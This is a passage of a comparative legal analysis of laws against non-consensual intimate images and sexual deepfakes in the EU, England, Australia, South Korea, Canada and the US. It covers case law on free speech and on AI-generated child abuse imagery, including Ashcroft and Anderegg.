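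Article 5 of the European Union's Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to criminalise two kinds of publication. The first is publishing images that depict a person's sexually explicit activities or intimate parts. The second is producing, manipulating or altering material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public. Both offences apply only to publication by means of information technology, without the person's consent, and where serious harm to the person is likely. Threats count only if they are meant to make the victim do, accept or refrain from something. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to write these rules into national law, with a maximum prison sentence of at least one year.

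The second part of Article 5 is narrower than the first. It refers only to sexual activities, so it doesn't clearly cover a nudified photograph of a woman standing still. It also requires making an image and "subsequently" publishing it, so, read literally, it excludes somebody who merely reposts another person's deepfake. A prosecutor could argue that the wording for authentic images covers both cases, since a fake nude also depicts a person's intimate parts in a loose sense, but that reading would make the separate provision largely redundant. The Directive sets only a minimum, so national parliaments can close both gaps by going beyond its text when they implement it.

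South Korea's Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes also has separate articles for camera images and for edited or synthesised ones. Until 2024, the maximum sentence for making or distributing a fake was five years, compared with seven for a camera image, and making a fake was a crime only if the maker intended to distribute it. After a wave of deepfakes of schoolgirls and other women on the messaging service Telegram, the National Assembly raised the maximum for fakes to seven years and dropped the requirement of intent to distribute. It also made possessing or watching such material an offence, with a maximum sentence of three years. Separate offences can carry equal penalties, but legislators have to update both to keep them equal.

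### Making an image and taking a photograph

Most of these laws deal with publication. Neither Canada's section 162.1 nor the American Act punishes someone who generates an intimate image and keeps it. Australia's federal law focuses on publication partly for constitutional reasons. Griffiths explains that the federal Parliament has power over telecommunications but no general power over technology, so it could make creation an aggravating factor in an online offence but probably not an offence on its own. The state of Victoria does not face that limit and punishes people who produce intimate images, including deepfakes, contrary to community standards.

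England has gone furthest in writing separate rules. Section 66E, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted into the 2003 Act, has been in force since 6 February 2026. It makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent and without reasonably believing in consent. The image must look wholly or partly like a photograph or film of the person, but not be one, or not be only that. The offence therefore covers only synthetic images, and a prosecutor must rule out the possibility that a camera took the whole picture.

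Section 66F covers people who ask for such an image. They are guilty even if nobody makes it, and wherever the person they asked is. Agreeing to an offer can count as a request. Because the section refers to requests directed or available to persons, it fits someone who commissions a fake on a forum better than someone who types a prompt into a private chatbot. For the chatbot user, creation under section 66E looks like the more natural charge. Both offences have a defence of reasonable excuse, which ministers must review within two years of commencement.

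The counterpart offence for cameras is section 66AB, from the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It will cover taking a photograph or recording a film that shows someone in an intimate state, without consent. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, notes that only some of the Act's provisions began on 29 June. In late July, the official text still marked section 66AB as not in force.

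The two offences have the same basic structure, and both carry a maximum sentence of six months in their basic form. Taking a photograph to humiliate the person, or for sexual gratification, will carry up to two years. Creating a fake with the same motive carries up to six months, because section 66E has no aggravated version. A man who hides a camera in the bathroom to get sexual pictures of his flatmate faces up to two years, as he already does under the law on voyeurism. If he instead uploads her holiday photograph to a nudification tool, he faces up to six months. This gap fits the harsher view of secret filming taken by both the Law Commission and the people surveyed by Umbach and colleagues.

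Until section 66AB comes into force, the law can be stricter about generated images than real ones. The existing voyeurism offence for recording someone's private act requires a sexual purpose. A man who photographs his sleeping girlfriend naked purely to embarrass her may therefore commit no offence until he shares or threatens to share the picture, whereas generating the same picture with software is itself an offence.

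The 2026 Act also has a schedule that extends the definition of "photograph" to computer-made images that look like photographs. The wider definition applies to sharing, and to a new offence of copying an intimate picture sent for limited viewing, such as in a disappearing message. It does not apply to section 66AB, which covers taking photographs, because only a camera can take one. The Act therefore distinguishes real from generated images only where the offender's act differs between them.

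Another new offence, in section 66AA, covers sharing semen-defaced pictures, which the Law Commission had left out of its scheme. It applies if a picture of someone has, "or appears to have", semen on it, so it covers both real semen and semen added digitally.

Time limits also differed between the offences. Magistrates' courts can normally try an offence only if the prosecution starts within six months of it. For creating or requesting a fake, Parliament allowed up to three years, provided the prosecution starts within six months of the prosecutor having enough evidence. The basic sharing offence still had the six-month limit when the 2026 Act passed. Under those limits, if a victim discovered a year later that a colleague had made a fake of her and passed it round the office with no provable motive, prosecutors could charge him with making it but not with sharing it. The 2026 Act extends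 the longer limit to basic sharing and to the basic offence of taking a photograph.

### Six images under four laws

An example makes these differences easier to compare. A man posts a picture of his former partner, an adult, on a public website. She is recognisable and did not consent. He wants to humiliate her and she suffers serious distress. The picture is one of the following:

1. a nude photograph that she took and sent to him privately;
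2. a holiday photograph that he edited to remove her clothes, so that she appears to stand naked on a balcony;
3. a realistic image of her having sex, which he generated entirely with software;
4. an obvious cartoon of her having sex, which he drew on a computer;
5. a photograph that another visitor openly took of her, naked, at a public nudist beach;
6. the photograph from the first example, which he sharpened before posting.

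The table gives the likely result of sharing an image under each text, with the maximum prison sentence. The European column shows the minimum that national law must cover, not the law of any one country.

| Image | Australia, s. 474.17A | England, s. 66B | United States, federal | EU, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private photograph | Offence, 6 years | Offence, 2 years | Offence (authentic), 2 years | Covered |
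| 2. Clothes edited out | Offence, 7 years | Offence, 2 years | Offence (forgery), 2 years | Doubtful |
| 3. Wholly generated | Offence, 7 years | Offence, 2 years | Offence (forgery), 2 years | Covered |
| 4. Obvious cartoon | Arguable | No offence | No offence | Probably not covered |
| 5. Nudist beach | Probably an offence, 6 years | Usually no offence | No offence | Covered if serious harm is likely |
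| 6. Sharpened photograph | Offence, 6 or perhaps 7 years | Offence, 2 years | Offence, arguably under either heading, 2 years | Covered |

All four texts cover the private photograph he posted, but they would differ if he had shown it to only one friend. English law counts showing a picture to one person as sharing. The European rule applies only if he makes the picture accessible to the public, and under American law he could argue that a private message isn't publication.

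The European Directive does not cover the edited holiday photograph, because she is naked in it but not engaged in anything sexual. It does cover the generated image, which shows a sexual act and which he both made and posted. US law covers either picture only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image. England's test is a little easier to meet, since a picture can appear to be a photograph, and appear to show her, even if a careful viewer notices that the hands are wrong. The US and English laws are therefore most likely to differ on clumsy fakes.

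The cartoon fails the English and American tests because nobody would take it for a photograph. The European drafters also had realistic fakes in mind, and their recitals refer to deepfakes that falsely appear authentic. Australian law does not expressly require the material to look like a photograph, so it might cover a recognisable cartoon that "depicts" her in sexual activity and that he created with technology. But a note in the Act describes the technology subsection as including "a realistic but false depiction", and the explanatory memorandum interprets "appears to depict" as covering a figure that a viewer could mistake for the person. Griffiths notes that the memorandum makes an exception for purely satirical pictures, which would help a newspaper cartoonist far more than a vengeful former partner.

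The sharpened photograph shows how carefully a drafter has to describe alteration. The man who sharpened it does not commit the English creation offence, because section 66E excludes changes to a photograph of someone if the result shows no person or intimate content that the original did not. Colorado's definition has a similar exclusion. The Australian aggravated offence has none, so on its literal words he is responsible for "alteration" and faces seven years instead of six. A court might well decide that Parliament meant only more significant changes.

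The American definition of a digital forgery is looser still. It covers an intimate picture created through software, including by "modifying" an authentic one, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic picture of the individual. A real nude photo that has been sharpened with software meets this definition, and arguably so does any nude taken on a modern phone, since the phone's software processes every picture. Nothing in the definition requires the picture to show something false. The word "forgery" and the separate offence for authentic images give a court strong reasons to read that requirement in. The penalty for publication is the same under both offences, but the forgery offence does not require proof that the person depicted expected privacy.

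### Exemptions written for cameras

Laws treat pictures taken on a nudist beach differently because they give different weight to the setting. American law excludes such a picture twice, in the definition of an intimate picture and in the element about voluntary public exposure. English law exempts a photograph taken in a place open to the public if the person had no reasonable expectation of privacy from being photographed and was, or the sharer reasonably believed they were, in the intimate state voluntarily. The exemption applies even when the sharer wants to humiliate the person. It might not apply if the beach banned cameras, because a visitor there could reasonably expect not to be photographed.

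Australian law has no equivalent exemption. A reasonable person would consider the public setting, but also a former partner's attempt to humiliate her, which would probably decide the case against him. The European text doesn't mention the setting and depends on lack of consent and the likelihood of serious harm.

If the beach photograph were generated but looked the same, he would commit an offence by posting it, although posting the real one would not be an offence. The English exemption applies only if the photograph "was taken" in a public place, and a generated image was not taken anywhere. This result makes sense, because she agreed to be naked in front of the people on that beach but did not agree to anything in the generated scene. Still, the offence treats real and generated images alike while its exemption does not, so an image's origin matters when an accused person relies on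 the exemption.

The exemption that Parliament enacted in 2023 does not protect someone who reasonably mistakes a generated picture for a real photograph taken in public. Suppose a travel blogger reposts a generated picture of a naked woman, reasonably believing it shows a real scene on a public beach. Reasonable belief is enough for other conditions of the exemption, such as that the woman was naked voluntarily, but the photograph must in fact have been taken in a public place. Because it was not, the blogger would have to rely on reasonable excuse or on a belief that she consented. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* changes the condition to "was, or A reasonably believes that it was, taken or recorded" in such a place, so the blogger's mistake about the picture's origin will also be protected.

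The American Act has the opposite problem, because Congress copied the condition about voluntary public exposure into the forgery offence. The prosecutor must prove that the person did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. For a fake, that could mean the invented scene, which nobody ever exposed, or the woman's body, which she may have exposed elsewhere. Under the second reading, women who visit nudist beaches or act in nude scenes would lose protection against realistic fakes.

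Kirkpatrick's forger, who restages an actor's published pornographic scene frame by frame, would have a good defence even on the first reading, because the actor really performed, in a commercial setting, what the picture depicts. In England the forger could not rely on the exemption for images that the person had already agreed to publish, because the actor agreed only to the release of the original film. English law here comes close to Kirkpatrick's view that the forger has taken an authority that belongs to the actor.

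If The Irish Times is right that the film in Cara Hunter's case was an unaltered recording of a stranger, the American Act would not cover it, because the identifiable person must herself appear in the picture, at least in part. The European rule on manipulated material requires someone to produce or alter material, and a false caption probably isn't enough. England's "appears to show" gives a prosecutor the best chance, especially as the stranger's face was obscured and Hunter's own photographs accompanied the clip, but a court would have to accept that a film can appear to show someone because of what people post beside it. In Australia, too, much would depend on how closely the stranger resembled her.

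### Suing over a fake

Prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges, and a victim may prefer to sue. Since 2022, US federal law has let her sue someone who discloses an intimate image of her knowing that she did not consent, or recklessly disregarding whether she did. She can claim her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs, and ask the court to order the defendant to stop.

The section does not mention fakes, and its wording fits them poorly. It defines the depicted individual as someone "whose body appears in whole or in part" in the picture, and it refers to the uncovered genitals of an identifiable individual. A nudified photograph shows the victim's face with anatomy that is not hers. Her lawyer could argue that a face is part of a body and that Congress meant to protect anyone recognisable in such a picture. But Congress did not define forgeries in this section,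 though it did in the criminal Act three years later, and a victim can't count on winning the argument.

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill that the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would settle the question. It would amend the 2022 section to let people sue over an "intimate digital forgery". Its definition resembles the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act but adds that the image must falsely represent the person, or the conduct or content that makes it intimate, so a sharpened photograph would not be a forgery. An image would count as a forgery even if it were labelled as fake. The bill would also move sexually explicit conduct out of the list about sexual fluids. This would correct the drafting error in both the 2022 section and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which borrows the section's definition.

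For fakes, the bill would go beyond the existing claim by letting a victim sue someone who disclosed a forgery, made or possessed one intending to disclose it, or asked for one and received it. She could also sue someone who made one without intending to disclose it, if that person knew or recklessly disregarded that she did not consent and that the image harmed her or was reasonably likely to. For an authentic image, she could still sue only over disclosure. The fixed sum would remain $150,000, rising to $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She would have ten years to sue from the day she reasonably discovered the violation, or from her eighteenth birthday if that came later.

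Some states already let victims sue over fabricated intimate images. New York's Civil Rights Law does so, according to the New York Criminal Lawyer Blog. Colorado's 2025 Act lets a victim recover the defendant's earnings from the image plus the greater of her actual losses or $150,000. The Act also sets an unusually demanding test for consent. The person shown must have signed a plain-language agreement that describes the image and states where and for how long it will be available, so spoken consent is not enough.

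The federal bill has not moved since January. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) reports that Hilton, whose former boyfriend leaked an explicit video of her when she was 19, returned to Washington on 17 November to press for a vote. She said that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), which tracks the positions of members of Congress, listed only eight public supporters and no public opponents on 2 December. In 2024 Senator Cynthia Lummis objected that an earlier version was too broad and could expose platforms to many lawsuits even when they tried in good faith to remove deepfakes. If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

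## Defending the rule against free speech challenges

In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that treated photographic and computer-made sexual images of children alike, because it violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Support for a ban is strongest when the images show children, so anyone defending a similar rule for images of adults has to explain why a court would not strike it down too.

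### The ban that failed

Paul Ferber, who ran a bookshop in Manhattan, sold an undercover police officer two sexual films of young boys. New York had made this a crime whether or not the films were obscene. Obscenity is a narrow legal category, which since *Miller v. California* (1973) has meant material that, taken as a whole, appeals to prurient interest, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. New York's highest court overturned Ferber's conviction because the statute covered material that was not obscene and might apply to medical or educational books.

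In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court put sexual films and photographs of real children in a category of their own, outside the First Amendment. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, reviewed the Court's reasons in an opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Protecting children from sexual exploitation is an interest of the highest importance. A film is a permanent record of the abuse, so circulating it harms the child again. Sales give people a financial motive to commit the abuse. Such films also rarely have much value. The arguments about the record and the motive apply only when a real child was filmed or photographed.

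The Court relied on the same arguments when it ruled on possession. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) had established that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene films at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the justices refused to extend that protection to sexual photographs of children because Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploited them, not to police anyone's thoughts.

Congress then widened the federal ban with the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996, which covered any picture that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" in sexually explicit conduct, including wholly computer-generated ones. Its wording resembles England's 1994 test, which is still in force. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry and several others sued, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the U.S. Supreme Court held the provision overbroad, meaning that it banned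 a substantial amount of lawful speech along with the unlawful. It covered films in which adult actors play teenagers, and one explicit scene was enough to make a film illegal, whatever the merit of the rest. The Court held that *Ferber* did not justify the ban, because a generated picture "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". In *Ferber*, the Court had even suggested simulation as a lawful alternative for artists, which the new Act would have made criminal too.

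The government's lawyers also argued that a ban covering only real pictures would be hard to enforce. A prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a picture shows a real child. The lawyers said that as software improved, more defendants would claim their pictures were made by a computer, and experts would find it harder to contradict them. They argued that the only way to keep convicting people who trade pictures of real abuse was to ban both kinds.

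Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, replied that this argument turned the First Amendment upside down, because a government may not "suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech". He was also unconvinced that fakes sustain the market for real material. If the two were interchangeable, he reasoned, few pornographers would risk prison by abusing children when they could use computer-generated images instead. Government lawyers suggested reading the Act as shifting the burden of proof, so that defendants could avoid conviction by proving that their images were lawful. Kennedy thought this raised serious constitutional difficulties, and that the defence Congress had written was too narrow in any case. It didn't cover possession or computer-generated images, so a defendant could prove that no child was involved and still be convicted.

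Other justices took the argument about proof more seriously. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2002) would have read "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from" and upheld the ban on computer-made images that fit that reading. She accepted that perhaps no defendant had yet escaped conviction by calling a real picture fake, but thought Congress did not have to wait for that to happen. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority's result on the facts of 2002, but added that if technology ever made it impossible to prove that a picture showed a real child, the government might have a compelling interest in restricting some narrow category of lawful speech.

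The majority's reply is hard to answer if the fake wrongs nobody, but much weaker if the fake shows a real, identifiable person. The 1996 Act had a separate clause for such fakes, covering "morphed" pictures, in which someone alters an innocent photograph of a real child to make the child appear in a sexual act. Nobody in the case challenged that clause, but Kennedy remarked that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children" and so are closer to the ones in *Ferber*.

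Lower courts have mostly followed that hint. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the First Amendment did not protect pornographic pictures of adults onto which a man had put his granddaughter's face. The court reasoned that she could suffer reputational and emotional harm even though nobody had abused her to make the pictures. Another appeals court, in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), was less sure that such pictures fell outside the First Amendment but still upheld the conviction. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire disagreed in *State v. Zidel* (2008), ruling that the state could not punish a camp photographer for merely possessing pictures in which he had pasted girls' heads onto the bodies of adult women in sexual scenes.

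A fake nude of an identifiable adult has more in common with these morphed pictures than with the imaginary children in *Ashcroft*, because both show a real person who can complain. But the interest in protecting adults is weaker, and courts have never put sexual pictures of adults in a special unprotected category.

### What Congress did in 2003

Congress responded to *Ashcroft* with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with the narrower "indistinguishable." The Act covers a digital or computer-generated image that is "indistinguishable" from one of a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the minor was real. It excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. The new wording is close to the reading O'Connor had proposed.

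The Act also widened the defence. An accused person can now avoid conviction by proving either that everyone who took part was an adult or that nobody used an actual minor to make the picture. The defence covers possession and wholly generated images, which addresses Kennedy's most specific complaint. The accused must raise it before trial, and cannot rely on the claim that no actual minor was used if the picture is a morphed image of an identifiable child.

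With these two changes, a prosecutor can begin by showing only that the picture looks real. If the accused does nothing, its origin never comes up. If he proves that it is synthetic, he goes free. The rule therefore treats real and synthetic pictures alike in what the prosecutor must prove, but not in what is criminal. This is a sensible compromise for somebody who made the picture and kept the project files. It is much harsher for somebody who downloaded it from a stranger because, as Kennedy pointed out in 2002, a person who didn't make a picture may have no way of showing who is in it, or whether anyone is. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the wider defence is enough.

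*Ashcroft* also struck down a ban on advertising material in a way that "conveys the impression" that it shows minors. Congress separately replaced that ban with a provision that punishes people who offer or seek material as child sexual abuse material, and the Court upheld it in *United States v. Williams* (2008). Under *Williams*, a seller is guilty if he believes, or wants the buyer to believe, that the material shows real children, even if it is computer-made or does not exist. The offence does not cover an offer of pictures openly described as computer-made.

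The third part of the repair relies on obscenity law. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code bans obscene pictures of minors in sexually explicit conduct, in any medium, and expressly doesn't require that the minor exist. It can apply regardless of how a picture was made because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity. But a jury has to apply the *Miller* test to each picture, and the ban doesn't cover pictures that are merely indecent.

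Prosecutors use this route for both drawings and AI output. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for a group of Midwestern states, upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images. It held that it makes no difference whether an obscene picture shows a real or a fictional child. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case, stressing that it concerned a hand-drawn cartoon that did not show a real or real-looking person. The Justice Department (2026) reported a jury verdict in June against a Missouri man named Koppenhaver, who had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as minors being abused. He also had pictures of real children, so the jury convicted him of both kinds of offence in the same trial.

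### United States v. Anderegg

*Stanley* has now become an obstacle to the obscenity route. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, allegedly installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it draw genitals, and produced hundreds of realistic sexual pictures of young children. Investigators found him after Meta, Instagram's parent company, reported that an account had sent such pictures to a minor and explained how to make them. The government concedes that none of the pictures shows an actual child or can be linked to one. Given that concession, the 2003 defence would have cleared him of an ordinary charge, and prosecutors instead charged him under section 1466A with production, distribution, transfer to a minor, and possession.

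The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyers first argued that *Stanley* didn't apply. They said that Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, but the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. They also said that *Stanley* protected only pictures of adults, but the judges replied that the decision was based on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

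The remaining question was whether the exception in *Osborne*, which allows states to punish possession of real abuse images, should extend to generated ones. Here the government gave four reasons:

- offenders could use the pictures to groom children;
- looking at them could make abuse seem normal;
- banning them would shrink the market for real material;
- prosecutors could no longer tell generated pictures from real ones.

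The court found that *Ashcroft* had already rejected all of the government's arguments. The justices had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the government only repeated its old arguments, and the judges' own review of the research was inconclusive. They admitted to "some misgivings" about following a decision that predates modern image generators, but said that only the Supreme Court could change it.

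Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, added a concurrence that another judge on the panel joined. In it, he asks the Supreme Court for guidance and raises an argument that the government had not made. Researchers found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset for training image generators. If a generator learns from such images, demand for its output might increase demand for real abuse images, which was the concern in *Osborne*. This argument is better than the four that failed because it restores the link between synthetic images and real children. But it would need evidence about the particular model, and the case had none.

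The ruling covers only obscene pictures that show no real person and are kept at home. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the pictures remain. A later defendant with morphed pictures of a neighbour's child could not rely on the ruling in the same way. Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a policy research group in Washington, think the older cases should be reconsidered. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the 2002 justices could not have imagined abuse imagery produced by AI at scale. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law on both obscenity and images of children.

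The factual problem that O'Connor and Thomas foresaw now exists. That alone doesn't defeat Kennedy's reply, which rested on a principle about lawful speech and would hold even if nobody could tell the pictures apart. But following that principle would have much more serious consequences now than it did in 2002.

### How American courts upheld laws on real images of adults

The *Ferber* category never covered images of adults, so legislators who wanted to punish "revenge porn" needed another justification. By May 2025 the highest courts of six states had upheld such laws against free speech challenges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Most applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free speech law, which requires the government to show that a law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The opinions in four of the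 states rely mainly on privacy.

In *State v. VanBuren* (2018), the Supreme Court of Vermont considered the case of a woman who had got into a man's Facebook account, found nude pictures that another woman had sent him, and posted them publicly. The court upheld the statute, reasoning that few things could be more private than such pictures. But the prosecution failed because the state couldn't show that the woman in the pictures had a reasonable expectation of privacy in them, as she had sent them to someone she was no longer in a relationship with.

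Bethany Austin, the defendant in the Illinois case, had found a neighbour's nude pictures among her fiancé's messages. After the engagement ended, she sent some of them to relatives and friends to explain why. In *People v. Austin* (2019) the Supreme Court of Illinois applied a more lenient test than Vermont's, reasoning that the law regulated a breach of privacy rather than what the pictures showed. Whether Austin broke the law depended on how she got the pictures and whether the neighbour agreed to their being shared, so someone who obtained the same pictures with permission to publish them would commit no crime.

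The Minnesota and Indiana supreme courts went back to strict scrutiny and also upheld their states' laws. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the defendant had used a former girlfriend's passwords to find a sexual video of her and then distributed it. In *State v. Katz* (2022), a man had filmed his girlfriend during sex and sent the clip to someone else. Both courts found a compelling interest in protecting people from this kind of exposure. They considered the statutes narrow enough because they required, among other things, that the accused knew or reasonably should have known that the person did not consent.

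### Whether the same reasoning covers fakes

Much of this reasoning does not transfer to a generated picture. The Illinois court's reasoning is the least useful, because it treated the law as content-neutral based on how the accused obtained the picture, and nobody obtains a fake in confidence. A law on fakes has to describe what the picture shows, so it would almost certainly face strict scrutiny. Vermont's argument also needs adjusting, since a fake nude reveals nothing the woman was hiding. Some of the limits that made these statutes narrow, such as requiring a reasonable expectation of privacy, don't apply to a picture of an event that never took place.

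A defender might instead argue that a fake is a damaging lie. The main obstacle is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor. Four justices held that speech doesn't lose protection merely because it is false, and that the usual remedy for a lie is to tell the truth. Two more agreed with the result but would have applied a less demanding test.

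*Alvarez* threatens laws on fakes less than it first appears to. The four justices in the plurality distinguished fraud, defamation and perjury, where a false statement causes a recognised harm, and the two who concurred noted that valid laws against lies usually require harm to specific victims. Alvarez's boast injured no one in particular, whereas a fake nude has a specific victim, and the federal offence requires proof that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. Telling people that an image is fake is also a poor remedy, as Cara Hunter found, and the Americans whom Kugler and Pace surveyed thought labelled sexual fakes no less wrong than unlabelled ones.

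But that finding about labels creates a problem for anyone who defends these laws as laws against lying, because a picture marked "fake" is not a lie. The Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), about a spoof advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe incest with his mother. Small print warned readers not to take it seriously. The Court ruled unanimously that Falwell could not recover damages for emotional distress, because he was a public figure and nobody would have read the piece as fact. A defendant prosecuted for an obviously fake sexual picture of a senator would cite this case first. The ruling would help the defendant much less if the picture showed a classmate, whose sex life is of no public interest.

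A better defence relies on the reasoning in the state decisions that applies equally to real and fake pictures. The Vermont and Illinois courts both noted that intimate pictures of private people have no bearing on public debate, and the Supreme Court gives speech on purely private matters less protection than speech about public affairs. The harms the courts described, such as lost jobs, harassment and humiliation, don't depend on the picture being real either. The interest at stake would then be people's control over their own sexual display, as in the autonomy account of the wrong. The cases on morphed pictures of children give this view some support.

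Mei (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that AI-generated content remains protected speech despite the harm it does, and that none of the established exceptions, such as obscenity or fighting words, comfortably fits non-consensual sexual imagery. Mei is right about the exceptions. A realistic nude of a woman standing in a room, for example, is probably not obscene under *Miller*. But the laws could still survive, because most of the state courts upheld their statutes under strict scrutiny while also declining to create a new exception. For fakes, the question is whether a court would find the state's interest as compelling when privacy in the ordinary sense is not at stake.

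A law that treats real and AI-generated intimate images alike would probably survive a free speech challenge when applied to a realistic fake of a private person that someone posts to hurt them. Its survival is much less certain for public figures and openly fake pictures, and least certain for pictures that the maker keeps to himself. In an American court, England's offence of creating a purported intimate image would immediately face a challenge under *Stanley*, as would any attempt to punish possession. The government could answer that *Stanley* and *Anderegg* involved no identifiable victim, but *Zidel* did involve identifiable girls, and the state still lost.

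### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that a court could apply strict scrutiny to the federal Act of 2025 because the Act regulates pictures by what they show. In the Act's favour, the Service's analysts point to features it shares with the state laws that survived free speech challenges: a demanding fault element, a focus on identifiable people, and exclusions for matters of public concern and for pictures in which an adult had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

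That last similarity holds only for authentic images. The forgery offence depends on consent instead, so it is less like the laws the state courts examined. But it covers only convincing fakes, which excludes most cartoons and crude satire, and with them many of the examples a challenger would want to use.

Writing parallel offences for real and forged images may also help. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck out two clauses of the 1996 Act but left standing those on real and morphed images of children, because Congress had put them in separate paragraphs. If a court found the forgery offence unconstitutional, it could strike out that offence and leave the one for photographs in place. A state with a single offence for both runs a greater risk. A judge might limit the statute to authentic images, as O'Connor wanted to limit the 1996 Act, but might instead strike it down as overbroad, which would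 also end the protection for real photographs.

Critics have objected more to the Act's requirement that platforms remove pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. They argue that platforms will also remove lawful pictures, and that the users who posted them have no way to contest the decision. The state rulings offer little guidance on this because the statutes in those cases did not require platforms to remove pictures. The lawsuit against Minnesota by xAI, the company behind Grok, also raises separate questions because it concerns duties on those who build image generators.

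### Courts that weigh interests

Outside the United States, courts usually accept that a ban on sexual images restricts expression and then ask whether the restriction is proportionate. This makes it easier to defend a rule that treats real and AI-generated images alike, because the government doesn't have to establish whether each kind of image falls into a protected category.

Canada is the clearest comparison. Section 163.1 of its Criminal Code covers a visual representation of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under eighteen and engaged in explicit sexual activity. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), decided a year before *Ashcroft*, the defendant challenged the ban on possession. The Supreme Court of Canada read "person" to include both real and imaginary people, so the ban covered drawings. The government conceded that the ban limited freedom of expression, and the dispute was over whether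 the limit was justified.

The Canadian government made much the same claims as the American one: such material helps offenders groom children, encourages their fantasies and makes abuse seem normal. Both cases involved the same mixed body of research, but the judges wanted different amounts of proof. The Canadian majority asked for a "reasoned apprehension of harm" without insisting on conclusive scientific evidence, and the government won. The American government lost because the majority wanted a direct connection between the picture and a crime.

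One of the Canadian court's two exceptions protects a written or visual work that the accused alone made and kept, and intended solely for personal use. The result resembles that in *Anderegg*, although the two courts reasoned differently. Anderegg might not benefit from the exception, since prosecutors say that he sent pictures to a minor. The requirement that the accused made the work "alone" fits someone drawing in a sketchbook, but it is unclear whether it covers someone who types a prompt into a generator trained on other people's pictures.

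The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects expression in Article 10 but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society, including to protect the rights of others. *Karttunen v. Finland* (2011) concerned a Finnish artist who exhibited sexual photographs of girls, downloaded from the internet, to criticize how easily people could find them. The Finnish courts convicted her without imposing a penalty, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected her complaint as clearly unfounded. Those pictures were real, so the case doesn't settle how the court would treat a synthetic work with the same purpose.

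Unlike the First Amendment, the Convention can also oblige governments to act, through the Article 8 right to private life. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), the court found a violation because Swedish law gave no effective remedy to a fourteen-year-old girl whose stepfather had hidden a camera in the bathroom. In *Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021), it found a violation because the Russian authorities had failed to protect a woman whose former partner published her intimate photographs and set up fake profiles in her name. A deepfake victim in a country with no relevant offence could bring a similar complaint, and the government would struggle to argue that free speech prevented it from legislating. The EU directive on violence against women requires member states to create the offences for adult images, and to respect freedom of expression and of the arts when they apply it.

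Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, only an implied freedom of political communication. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a New South Wales judge upheld convictions for possessing sexual cartoons of child characters from *The Simpsons*, after deciding that a fictional character could count as a "person" under the law.

In the EU, Directive 2011/93 requires member states to ban sexually explicit material that shows a child, a person who appears to be a child, or "realistic images" of a child. The ban on realistic images covers photorealistic AI output, although the directive doesn't mention AI. In 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement that would address such output more explicitly.

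Under the 2011 directive's version of the private-use exception, member states may choose not to punish someone who makes realistic images and keeps them solely for private use, provided there is no risk of dissemination and nobody used real abuse material to produce them. This last condition is hard to apply to AI generators. If a generator's training data contained abuse photographs, a prosecutor could argue that the exception covers none of its images, even those its user has never shown to anyone.

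## Proving a case when the image's origin is unknown

When the US government defended its ban on computer-made images of children in 2002, its lawyers predicted that defendants would call real pictures fake. A person accused of sharing an intimate image of an adult could now make the same claim. Doubt about the image's origin helps the accused only if the offence requires the prosecutor to prove it.

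### What each form of offence requires

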